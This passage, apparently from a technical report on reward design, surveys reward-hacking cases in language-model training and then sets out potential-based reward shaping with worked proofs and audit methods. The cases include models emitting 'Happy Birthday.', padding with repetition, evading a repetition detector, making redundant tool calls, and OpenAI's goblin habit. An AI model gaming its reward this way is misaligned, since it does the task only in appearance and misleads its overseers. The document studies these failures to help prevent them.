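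Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, make a stronger case that process rewards are worth keeping. When they summed the scores for each step of a solution, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. Their reward model scored planning a solution higher than carrying it out, because the calculations could contain errors, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. They then replaced the sum with the minimum, so that the worst step determined the value of the whole solution. Training with process rewards then matched the accuracy of training with a reward for correct answers in about 30% as many training steps.

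When process rewards were the only signal, using the minimum delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it. At step 270, the reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The reward model scored each step without access to the steps after it, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by adding a reward for correct answers on about a tenth of the problems. This mixture also produced their best model, which had an average accuracy of 53.3%.

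Shaping terms can still be exploited when the correct answer is known. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, shortly after the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The collapse took only five model updates. The researchers tried withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

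*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same warning signs for two other process rewards. In both cases, the reward rises quickly while the text becomes repetitive and accuracy falls. The paper addresses this by making each step's reward depend on the final outcome.

The same mistake is possible when a reward counts actions instead of reasoning steps. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, such as a database of compounds. As a test, they rewarded only recall, the share of the calls on each question's reference list that the model made. Extra calls can raise recall but never lower it. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 on the reference lists, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It found nearly all the right tools, but in 97%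 of cases it used up its allowance of calls before giving an answer.

When the reward combined recall with precision, the share of the model's calls that were on the reference list, the average fell to 3.06 calls and the model answered every time. The experiment is unusually clear evidence about a single term because Dariani and colleagues trained from the same starting model for the same 100 steps and skipped the preliminary training on worked examples, which might have hidden the problem.

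### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

A reward can also fail without offering anything to collect repeatedly. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, with a reward for the height of the brick's underside. Stacking the brick raises its underside, but so does turning it upside down on the table, and the arm flipped the brick over. Height was a good proxy for stacking as long as the brick stayed upright, but the reward gave the arm a reason to turn it. Testing directly whether one brick rests on the other would prevent this exploit.

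Length is a similar proxy for careful reasoning in language models. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that models rewarded only for correct answers wrote longer and longer reasoning until it no longer fitted in the space available, and accuracy fell. They added a length term that favoured short reasoning when the answer was right and penalized wrong answers less if the reasoning was long, which was meant to make the model think for longer about questions it found hard. The new reward made training more stable and improved results on several tests.

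With enough training, however, the model began to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. A model that cannot solve a question can improve its reward only by writing a longer wrong answer. The model also wrote "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues used as a rough count of how often it tried a different approach. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, which worked best when applied to the repeated words rather than the whole response. With the penalty, the trained model did better on the tests and wrote less. The penalty had to be stronger when the model was getting few questions right, so a setting that works late in training may be too weak at the start.

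Other projects limited how much the model could gain from length. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model trained to reason about charts padded its answers with line breaks and other filler, and in some runs training never recovered. To fix this, the project gave half the length reward at 100 tokens (word fragments) and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that answers grew gradually. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards for length. It describes a separate reward for keywords that suggest reasoning, capped at 20 so that the model would not learn only to produce the keywords.

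A length reward does not always lead to padding. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics problems without known answers, rewarding only the format and length of its responses. Early responses were very repetitive, but the repetition largely disappeared after 15 training steps and did not return. A model trained on correct answers showed the same early repetition, so the length term was probably not the cause. An auditor who looked only at the first few steps might have wrongly blamed the length term.

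Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has exploited its reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to pick the better of two research ideas. Its reward depended on whether the choice was correct and whether the answer followed the required format. Late in training, its output first grew very long and then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and state a choice. The reward returned to about its earlier level. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking because the model had stopped reasoning. That is right if the designers wanted reasons that a person could read, but not if they wanted only accurate choices, which the model had found a way to make using fewer tokens.

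Tool-use bonuses show a milder failure, in which the model does what the term rewards without getting better at the task. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes such a bonus for computer-use agents, which can either click through a program or call tools that do the work directly. Within 23 training steps, the bonus raised the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent used a tool from 3% to 33%, but accuracy on new tasks did not change. Almost all the calls ran without an error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task required. The software reported success even when a search had matched nothing, so anyone monitoring its reports would have missed the problem.

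A model can exploit a tool-use bonus even when it is given only for correct final answers, by adding a useless call to a problem it would have solved anyway. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus of this type on models that reason about images. The share of responses with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a zoom tool increased both the number of cases in which the tool helped and the number in which it did harm.

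*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using tool rewards only in a first stage of training and rewarding correct answers alone in a second. In the first stage, rewarding every tool call led to many redundant calls, while rewarding calls only when the answer was right made the model too cautious to explore. After training with both kinds of tool reward, the model still made three to five calls per problem in the second stage, without a bonus for them. The term's effect thus outlasted its removal, which a designer wants only when the habit is useful.

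The chemistry experiment has a less obvious gap between proxy and goal. The repaired reward scored the model's tool calls against the reference list but did not score its answer. Dariani and colleagues found that further training with this reward improved tool choice in one of the models that had first learned from worked examples, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. The difference is only 11 of 200 questions, and another model improved on both measures, so chance may explain part of it. Still, nothing in the reward would have stopped a decline in correct answers.

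### The goblin reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose effects spread well beyond the setting in which the company applied it. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", was instructed to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style during reinforcement learning. The reward was meant to represent something the designers wanted, not to speed up learning, so it is not a shaping term, although shaping terms can fail in the same way.

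The first signs appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, because a single goblin in a metaphor does no harm and no test score had dropped.

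After GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a much larger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which might have explained part of the difference. But the instructions could not easily explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

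The audit that followed used responses that training had already produced. Reinforcement learning for language models usually generates several responses to the same task and scores each of them. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not, and checked which scored higher under each reward. Some tasks invite talk of goblins and some earn higher scores than others, so comparing responses across tasks would have mixed these differences with the effect of the words. The Nerdy reward stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

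This comparison is easy to run and needs no access to the inside of the reward model, but it cannot show that the word itself raised the reward. A response that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may be what raised the reward. To isolate the word's effect, an auditor would have to change only that word. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and does not show how much higher the scores were. The method also requires knowing which words to look for, which OpenAI did because people had already noticed the goblins.

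An experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) suggests that rewarding a word is enough to produce a habit of using it. Researchers raised the reward model's score by half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to use the word sooner than models that did not, but both kinds eventually used it in nearly all their responses.

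The Nerdy reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, so it did not directly explain why goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the instructions, and concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without them. Reusing the model's own text may have strengthened the habit, because a model trained on responses from an earlier round of reinforcement learning learns to imitate any habits they contain. OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

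OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 used the words less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppressed the habit in Codex without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to restore the goblin mentions.

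## Shaping terms that provably leave the best policy unchanged

A potential-based term would have removed the simulated bicycle's incentive to ride in circles, because it makes the agent pay for moving away from the goal again. For a move from state s to state s′, it adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. The guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved for such terms holds in any environment, for any original reward R and for any bounded Φ, so the potential does not have to be a good guess. A reviewer who recognises this form has to check how the reward function handles discounting and the ends of episodes, but not whether Φ makes sense.

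### Why the term cancels out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on where the path starts and ends, not on its route. If the agent acts forever and γ is below 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

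A second proof shows what happens to individual actions. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

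Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the shaped task's optimal values must be Q\* − Φ. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action available in a state, which leaves the best action unchanged. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, according to Toryn Klassen's slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, so a policy that falls 2 points short of the best one without shaping also falls exactly 2 points short with it.

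### The loop with numbers

Klassen's slides show the cancellation in a row of four positions, where each move gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. The slides replace the exploitable bonus of 3 for each move to the right with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions. The table compares the total reward for three routes from the leftmost position.

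| Route | No shaping | Bonus of 3 per move right | Potentials, goal at 9 | Potentials, goal at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 | 97 |
| One step forward and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 | 95 |
| Ten times forward and back, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 | 77 |

The bonus gives the agent more reward the longer it takes to reach the goal, whereas the potentials change every route's total reward by the same amount. That amount is 9 if the goal has a potential of 9, and 0 if the goal has a potential of 0.

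The shaping term subtracts 9 when the agent reaches the goal, because the potential drops from 9 to 0 on that step. The last column doesn't show this subtraction. In the code it looks like a penalty for reaching the goal, which would worry most reviewers, but it only cancels the 9 points the agent collected on the way.

Discounting produces more steps of this kind. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 100 to one of 101 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, a small penalty for progress. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that any continuous potential creates some rewards with the wrong sign. Positive potentials penalize small improvements, and negative ones reward small setbacks. An agent that stands still at a potential of −100 earns 1 point at every step, which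 seems to encourage doing nothing. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted sum of those points is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, but the agent would collect the same 100 points of shaping whatever it did from that state. The sign of a single shaping reward is therefore poor evidence of a mistake.

### Why no other form is always safe

The theorem's converse also holds. If a term is not potential-based, it changes the best policy for some environment and some reward. Jenner and colleagues argue from two endless courses of action that begin in the same state. Suppose the term adds up to 5 over the first and 3 over the second. An environment could offer the agent exactly this choice, with an original reward that makes the second course better by 1. Adding the term makes the first course better by 1, so the best policy changes.

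To avoid this, the term must have the same total, C(s), over every trajectory that starts in s. Then C(s) = F(s, s′) + γC(s′) for every possible move from s to s′, so F(s, s′) = C(s) − γC(s′). This is the potential-based form with Φ = −C.

Ng and colleagues proved the converse, that only potential-based terms are safe, for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Most designers know something, such as that an agent on a board cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds even when the designer knows some moves are impossible, provided that whenever two different next states are possible, the environment might let the agent choose between them. For example, knowing that the agent moves on a grid, but not where the walls are, doesn't make any other form safe.

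When the environment is fully known, a term can be shown to be harmless even if it is not potential-based. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has such terms. A simple example is an extra penalty for an action that was already the worst one available. A term that fails the algebraic test is therefore not guaranteed to be harmless but may still be, and the auditor has to find out whether it does any damage in the environment where the agent will train.

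### Conditions on discounting and endings

The discount factor in the shaping term must match the learner's. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that designers sometimes leave the discount out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward at every step for being in a promising state. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 stands next to a goal worth 1, on a square with a potential of 9. It can enter the goal, which has a potential of 0 and ends the episode, or wait forever. Without the discount, entering returns 1 − 9 = −8 and waiting returns 0, so the agent learns to wait. With the correct term, waiting returns −9, so entering is still the better choice.

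| Training reward | Return for entering | Return for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1 | 0 |
| Correct term | −8 | −9 |
| Discount left out | −8 | 0 |

With the correct shaping term, entering the goal is still worth 1 point more than waiting. If the term omits the discount, the agent does better by waiting next to the goal indefinitely. The same mismatch arises if someone changes the learner's discount factor but not the shaping term.

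The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. An episode that stops after N steps leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) in the return, and the agent's actions influence which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, moving to the first returns 1,000γ and moving to the second returns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 990 and 109.9. Setting both end potentials to zero restores the original returns of 0 and 100.

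Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move of each episode. According to the 2017 paper, this fails because it leaves γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) in the return, so the same problem reappears one step earlier. In Klassen's row, a potential of 9 at the goal is harmless only because there is one goal and no discounting, so every finished episode has the same 9 points left over.

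Training programs often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, which is easier to overlook than an episode ending at the goal. According to Grześ, the state where the episode is cut off counts as an end state and needs a potential of zero for that episode. It can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. An auditor should therefore check every way the program can stop an episode.

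The condition also matters when there are several learners. A shaping term should then preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Potential-based terms do this even if every agent has a different potential. Grześ discusses a two-step game in which two agents earn 10 if their second choices match and −10 if they don't. The first agent can instead take a safe 9 at the start. If the mismatched ending kept a potential of 25, with all other potentials at zero and no discounting, a mismatch would earn 15, and failing to coordinate would become an equilibrium.

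Without discounting, the leftover potential does not shrink over time, so the proof needs episodes that end. Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no further reward. Klassen's row does not strictly meet this condition, because an agent can go back and forth forever. But it meets Grześ's condition, that the agent can reach the goal from anywhere and loses reward at every step until it does.

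### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based term to the reward has the same effect on Q-learning and similar algorithms as adding Φ(s) to their initial estimates of Q\*(s, a) instead.

A single Q-learning update shows why. Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state, minus the current estimate. For a move in Klassen's row from potential 3 to potential 6, a learner with shaping and initial estimates of 0 has an error of (−1 + 3) + 0 − 0 = 2. A learner without shaping that starts from estimates of 3 and 6 has an error of −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. Both make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by Φ(s), and the same holds after the next update. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state,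 so if the two learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most do, they behave identically.

According to Niekum, an agent can "learn away" potential-based shaping, as it would any wrong first guess, whereas the rewards that scored highest in the search in the Hungry-Thirsty grid define a new problem.

The equivalence also gives a way to measure the effect of small penalties. Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), as long as no episode ends. The best meal-only reward in the boxes experiment included a shift of −0.005, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a potential of 0.5. The shift therefore encouraged exploration exactly as much as raising every initial estimate by 0.5 would have.

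Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly when the learner uses a table. A neural network has no table to fill in, so the shaping term remains the easier way to give it an initial guess.

### Potentials that change or depend on the action

The theorem also holds for potentials that change over time. The term is then γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the sum still cancels because each potential appears once with each sign. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of initial estimates can reproduce the effect of a potential that keeps changing.

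A potential may also depend on the action, in the form γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), but the agent must then add the potentials back before it chooses an action. The shaped values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. Suppose two actions are truly worth 10 and 9 and have potentials of 5 and 0. Their shaped values are 5 and 9, so an agent that picks the higher one picks the wrong action. An auditor who finds an action-dependent potential should therefore check the code that selects actions as well as the reward.

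People often have advice that is not a potential, such as "moving right or down is good". A method called dynamic potential-based advice was meant to use such advice without changing the best policy, but it failed. It learns a potential that satisfies Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranged, this makes the shaping term equal to the advice, so the guarantee seemed to hold. The method's designers believed that agents needed no correction if Φ started at zero.

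Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The amount to add back is the current potential, not the initial one, and the current potential stops being zero as soon as learning begins. The result should have looked suspicious anyway, because once Φ has settled, the agent trains on R plus the advice, and no theorem guarantees that this sum has the same best policy as R. The method's original tests, on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, used helpful advice and so did not expose the problem. When Behboudian and colleagues added the missing correction, bad advice stopped changing the final policy, but good advice also stopped speeding up learning.

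Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed fading the advice out. Their method biases the agent's choices towards the advice at first, then reduces the bias to zero during training. It sped up learning with good advice and still reached the best policy with bad advice. Protection against bad advice depends on this schedule, so an auditor has to check that the bias reaches zero and that enough training remains afterwards for the agent to unlearn any mistakes the advice caused.

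The fading method is a poor fit for tasks that need exploration throughout training. Forbes and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without an exploration bonus. They also tested two methods that add the bonus and subtract it later, one of them at the last step of the episode. All three preserve the best policies, but none did better than the plain bonus, which has no such guarantee. Subtracting the bonus late is a problem in long episodes because the amount subtracted must grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay to cancel the bonus in the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps means subtracting about 23,000.

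Forbes and colleagues then built a method that changes the bonus only when it would alter which action is best, and it outperformed the plain bonus. The method relies on the agent's own estimates of each action's value, so in practice its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

Two other recent methods avoid designing a potential by hand. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. They prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit that is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and never more than 1. Across 40 Atari games, the method sped up training and worked best with η at about 2, which is outside the range the proof covers.

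*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a small vision-language model to judge which of two images shows a state closer to the goal, then trains a preference model on those judgments. An earlier method used such a preference model as the reward itself, so wrong judgments could teach the robot the wrong task. Müller and Kudenko use theirs as a potential, so wrong judgments can slow learning but can't change the best policy. Reaching the goal earns 1 and the goal's potential is 0, so they limit the potential to 0.9. The final move then always earns at least 0.1 after the previous state's potential is subtracted. In simulated robot tasks, agents with this shaping needed less experience to learn, although the small model made more labelling mistakes than a large one might have.

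### Other harmless changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the set of best policies in a given environment. The table lists the kinds an auditor is most likely to meet, along with constant shifts.

| Change to the reward | When it leaves the best policies unchanged |
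|---|---|
| Adding a potential-based term | In any environment, if the conditions on discounting and endings hold |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | In any environment, for a learner that only maximises return |
| Adding the same number at every step | If episodes never end or all have the same length |
| Moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing the average | As long as the probabilities stay the same |
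| Changing the reward for a move that cannot happen | As long as the move remains impossible |
| Lowering the reward for actions that were already worse than the best | In the environment for which someone has worked out the best actions |

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can influence the length of an episode. In Klassen's row, adding 2 turns the penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, so the agent's best plan is never to reach the goal.

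Scaling has an exception too. Some algorithms train agents to act partly at random, choosing better actions more often but not always. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based terms leave such policies unchanged but scaling does not. Under one common rule, an agent picks an action worth 1 point more than its only alternative about 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards raises this to 88%.

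In a known environment, the harmless changes are exactly those that can be made by choosing any new set of state values and then setting the rewards so that the original best actions achieve those values on average and all other actions fall short. This description does not save an auditor much work, because using it requires already knowing the best actions.

### The double reward for thirst

Moving reward between chance outcomes solves the puzzle of the Hungry-Thirsty grid, where the most successful reward gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The agent becomes fed only by eating, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. By the next step, thirst has returned with probability 0.1, and nothing that the agent can do at the food changes this. Every meal therefore leads to an average reward of

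0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

A reward of 0.55 in both fed states would give every policy the same expected return as the original numbers. The doubling therefore gives the agent no incentive to be thirsty, and it could not mislead an agent that finds the best policy. The search tried only preset values, so this pair may have been a convenient way to reach a good average.

Two details could have changed this answer, but neither does. First, Singh and colleagues reward the agent for the state it is in, while the result of Skalse and colleagues concerns rewards for the state it reaches. A potential-based term converts one into the other. If r(s) is the reward for being in state s and Φ = r, then r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) = γr(s′), which depends only on the state the agent reaches. Second, in Niekum's description of the grid, thirst cannot return on the first step after a drink. The agent spends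 that step at the water, and the food is always in a different corner, so the chance of thirst after a meal is still 0.1.

Much stranger pairs of rewards would work equally well. Rewards of −8 for being fed and thirsty and 1.5 for being fed and not thirsty also average 0.55. A reviewer would almost certainly report the −8 as a bug because it severely punishes the agent right after some of its meals, but the best policies are the same.

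They are the same only while the probability of thirst returning stays at 0.1. If thirst returned half the time, a meal would earn 0.75 on average with the original numbers and −3.25 with the stranger pair. An agent trained on the stranger pair would then do better never to eat. The original numbers could also cause trouble if the grid offered a choice of foods. Salty food that caused thirst 90% of the time would earn 0.95 on average, against 0.55 for plain food, even though the agent has to walk to the water before it can eat again.

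Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a redistribution that kept the action's average reward the same under the old probabilities can give it any average under the new ones. If the probabilities change for every action, any policy could look like the best. This matters when an agent trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where the probabilities are rarely identical. A potential-based term avoids this problem because its proof holds for any probabilities.

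### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem shows only that R + F has the same best policy as R, so it doesn't rule out faults in R. Adding a potential-based term to the CoastRunners score would have left circling in the lagoon ahead of finishing the race by the same margin.

A shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged does not necessarily speed up learning. Ng and colleagues suggested that a good potential would approximate the highest return available from each state. In one of their test grids, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80% of the time, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the approximation were perfect, the best action in every state would have a shaped value of zero. Parr notes that a standard planning method starting from zero would then finish in a single pass.

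A learner that starts from other values may gain much less. Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents this perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents with initial estimates of 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 1, every untried action looks better than the best one really is, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. With estimates of −1, the first mediocre action it tries may look better than the rest, so the agent keeps choosing it. Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant to suit the initial estimates.

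Wiewiora notes that when a task has a distant goal and the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. A potential that is too pessimistic has the same effect.

Parr says that after the 1999 paper everybody changed how they do shaping. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), however, most successes in robotics have used ordinary shaping without the guarantee, and reports of faster learning with potentials come mainly from grid worlds and small systems. An auditor of a robot's reward should therefore not expect most of its shaping terms to pass the algebraic test.

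The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which a real learner may never reach. If two agents stop training early, one with shaping and one without, they can behave quite differently even though their best policies are identical. Shaping can also change the behavior of an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, like the bird that searched for worms. Over d steps, the shaping terms add up to γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the first part does not cancel because the plan stops there. The agent therefore heads for states with a high potential at the edge of its planning range. This can be very useful, and designers of planning programs keep the potential at that edge on purpose. But a bad potential can mislead the agent for as long as it uses the shaped reward, since it never plans far enough ahead for the terms to cancel.

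## Splitting a reward into shaping and remainder

Reward code rarely includes a note on whether a term is potential-based. The designer may have written the term as a bonus for progress or copied it from another project, or it may be one of many tendencies in a reward model. An auditor can still test a term F by looking at the reward it gives on individual moves. If some potential Φ makes γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) equal to that reward on every move, F cannot change the best policy. If no potential fits exactly, the auditor can subtract the closest fit from F. Any effect F has on the best policy must come from the remainder, called the residual.

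Some terms can immediately be ruled out as potential-based. An ordinary potential depends on states, not actions, so a potential-based term must give the same reward for any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. In the Hungry-Thirsty grid, an agent stays where it is whether it walks into a wall or tries to eat where there is no food, so a term that penalizes only one of these actions cannot come from a potential.

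### Loops and alternative routes

Without discounting, a potential-based term adds Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward at each step, so its total is zero whenever the agent returns to its starting state. Conversely, if the agent can get from any state to any other and a term sums to zero around every closed loop, the term is potential-based. The bonus of 3 for each move to the right in Klassen's row is not potential-based, because a step right and a step back add a total of 3.

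Instead of listing every loop, an auditor can set Φ to zero in one state, work outwards, and give each new state the potential that matches the reward for moving there. The rewards for all other moves can then be checked against these potentials. On an open 10-by-10 grid, the agent can make 360 different moves, of which 99 determine the potentials and 261 test them.

The loop test fails when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, going from X to Y and back gives a discounted total of 0.81Φ(X) − Φ(X), which is zero only if Φ(X) is zero. Worse, whatever the rewards on a single loop, some potential fits them, because the loop has as many unknown potentials as moves and the equations always have a solution. Suppose the agent gets 3 for moving from X to Y and nothing for moving back. Potentials of about −15.8 for X and −14.2 for Y reproduce both rewards, although this is the same exploitable bonus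 as before.

The potentials fit because an agent that can only go round the loop has no choice for the bonus to distort. Suppose it can also leave Y for a goal that ends the episode, with no bonus for doing so. The goal's potential is zero, so Φ(Y) would have to be zero too, and no potential fits. The log of a well-trained agent is therefore poor evidence. If it shows only one way out of each state, a potential always fits, namely minus the discounted total that the term pays from that state onward. An auditor needs data from an agent that tries different actions, or the ability to query the term on any move.

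Jenner and colleagues describe a test that compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. A potential-based term must give both routes in a pair the same discounted total. If any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one step later, passing the test proves that a term is potential-based. Otherwise passing may prove nothing, as when an agent must choose at the start between two corridors that never meet. No two routes then share an end, so even a term that gives more reward in one corridor passes.

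An agent that can undo every move always meets the condition, because both routes can return to the start. The test is then whether, from any given state, stepping to a neighbour and back gives the same discounted total for every neighbour. In the middle of Klassen's row, with γ = 0.9, the bonus totals 3 for going right and then left but only 2.7 for going left and then right, so it fails the test. The agent cannot undo a move that ends the episode, so the auditor has to check those moves separately.

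### Fitting a potential

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that an agent in state A can reach C, where the episode ends, either directly or through B. A term pays 0.7 for the move from A to B, −3 for B to C and −2 for A to C. Since Φ(C) = 0, the last two payments are simply −Φ(B) and −Φ(A), which gives Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(A) = 2. The first payment is then a check, and it passes:

0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7

Both routes pay −2 in total, because the detour pays 0.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2, so the term is harmless.

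If we raise the term's first reward to 1.7, the term gives −1 for the detour and still gives −2 for the direct route, a difference of 1 in the detour's favour. The best policy then changes if the direct route is better by less than 1 under the original reward.

With many states, an auditor would fit the potentials by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Here the best fit is Φ(A) = 1.64 and Φ(B) = 3.32, and it leaves these residuals:

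| Move | Payment | Best potential-based fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| B to C | −3 | −3.32 | 0.32 |
| A to C | −2 | −1.64 | −0.36 |

The residual gives the detour a return of 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.64 and the direct route a return of −0.36, so the detour is still better by 1. But the fit has spread the mismatch over all three moves, although only one reward changed. Raising the reward for B to C by 1.11 instead, or lowering the one for A to C by 1, would have left the same residual. The fit can show that the rewards conflict and by how much, but not which of them is wrong.

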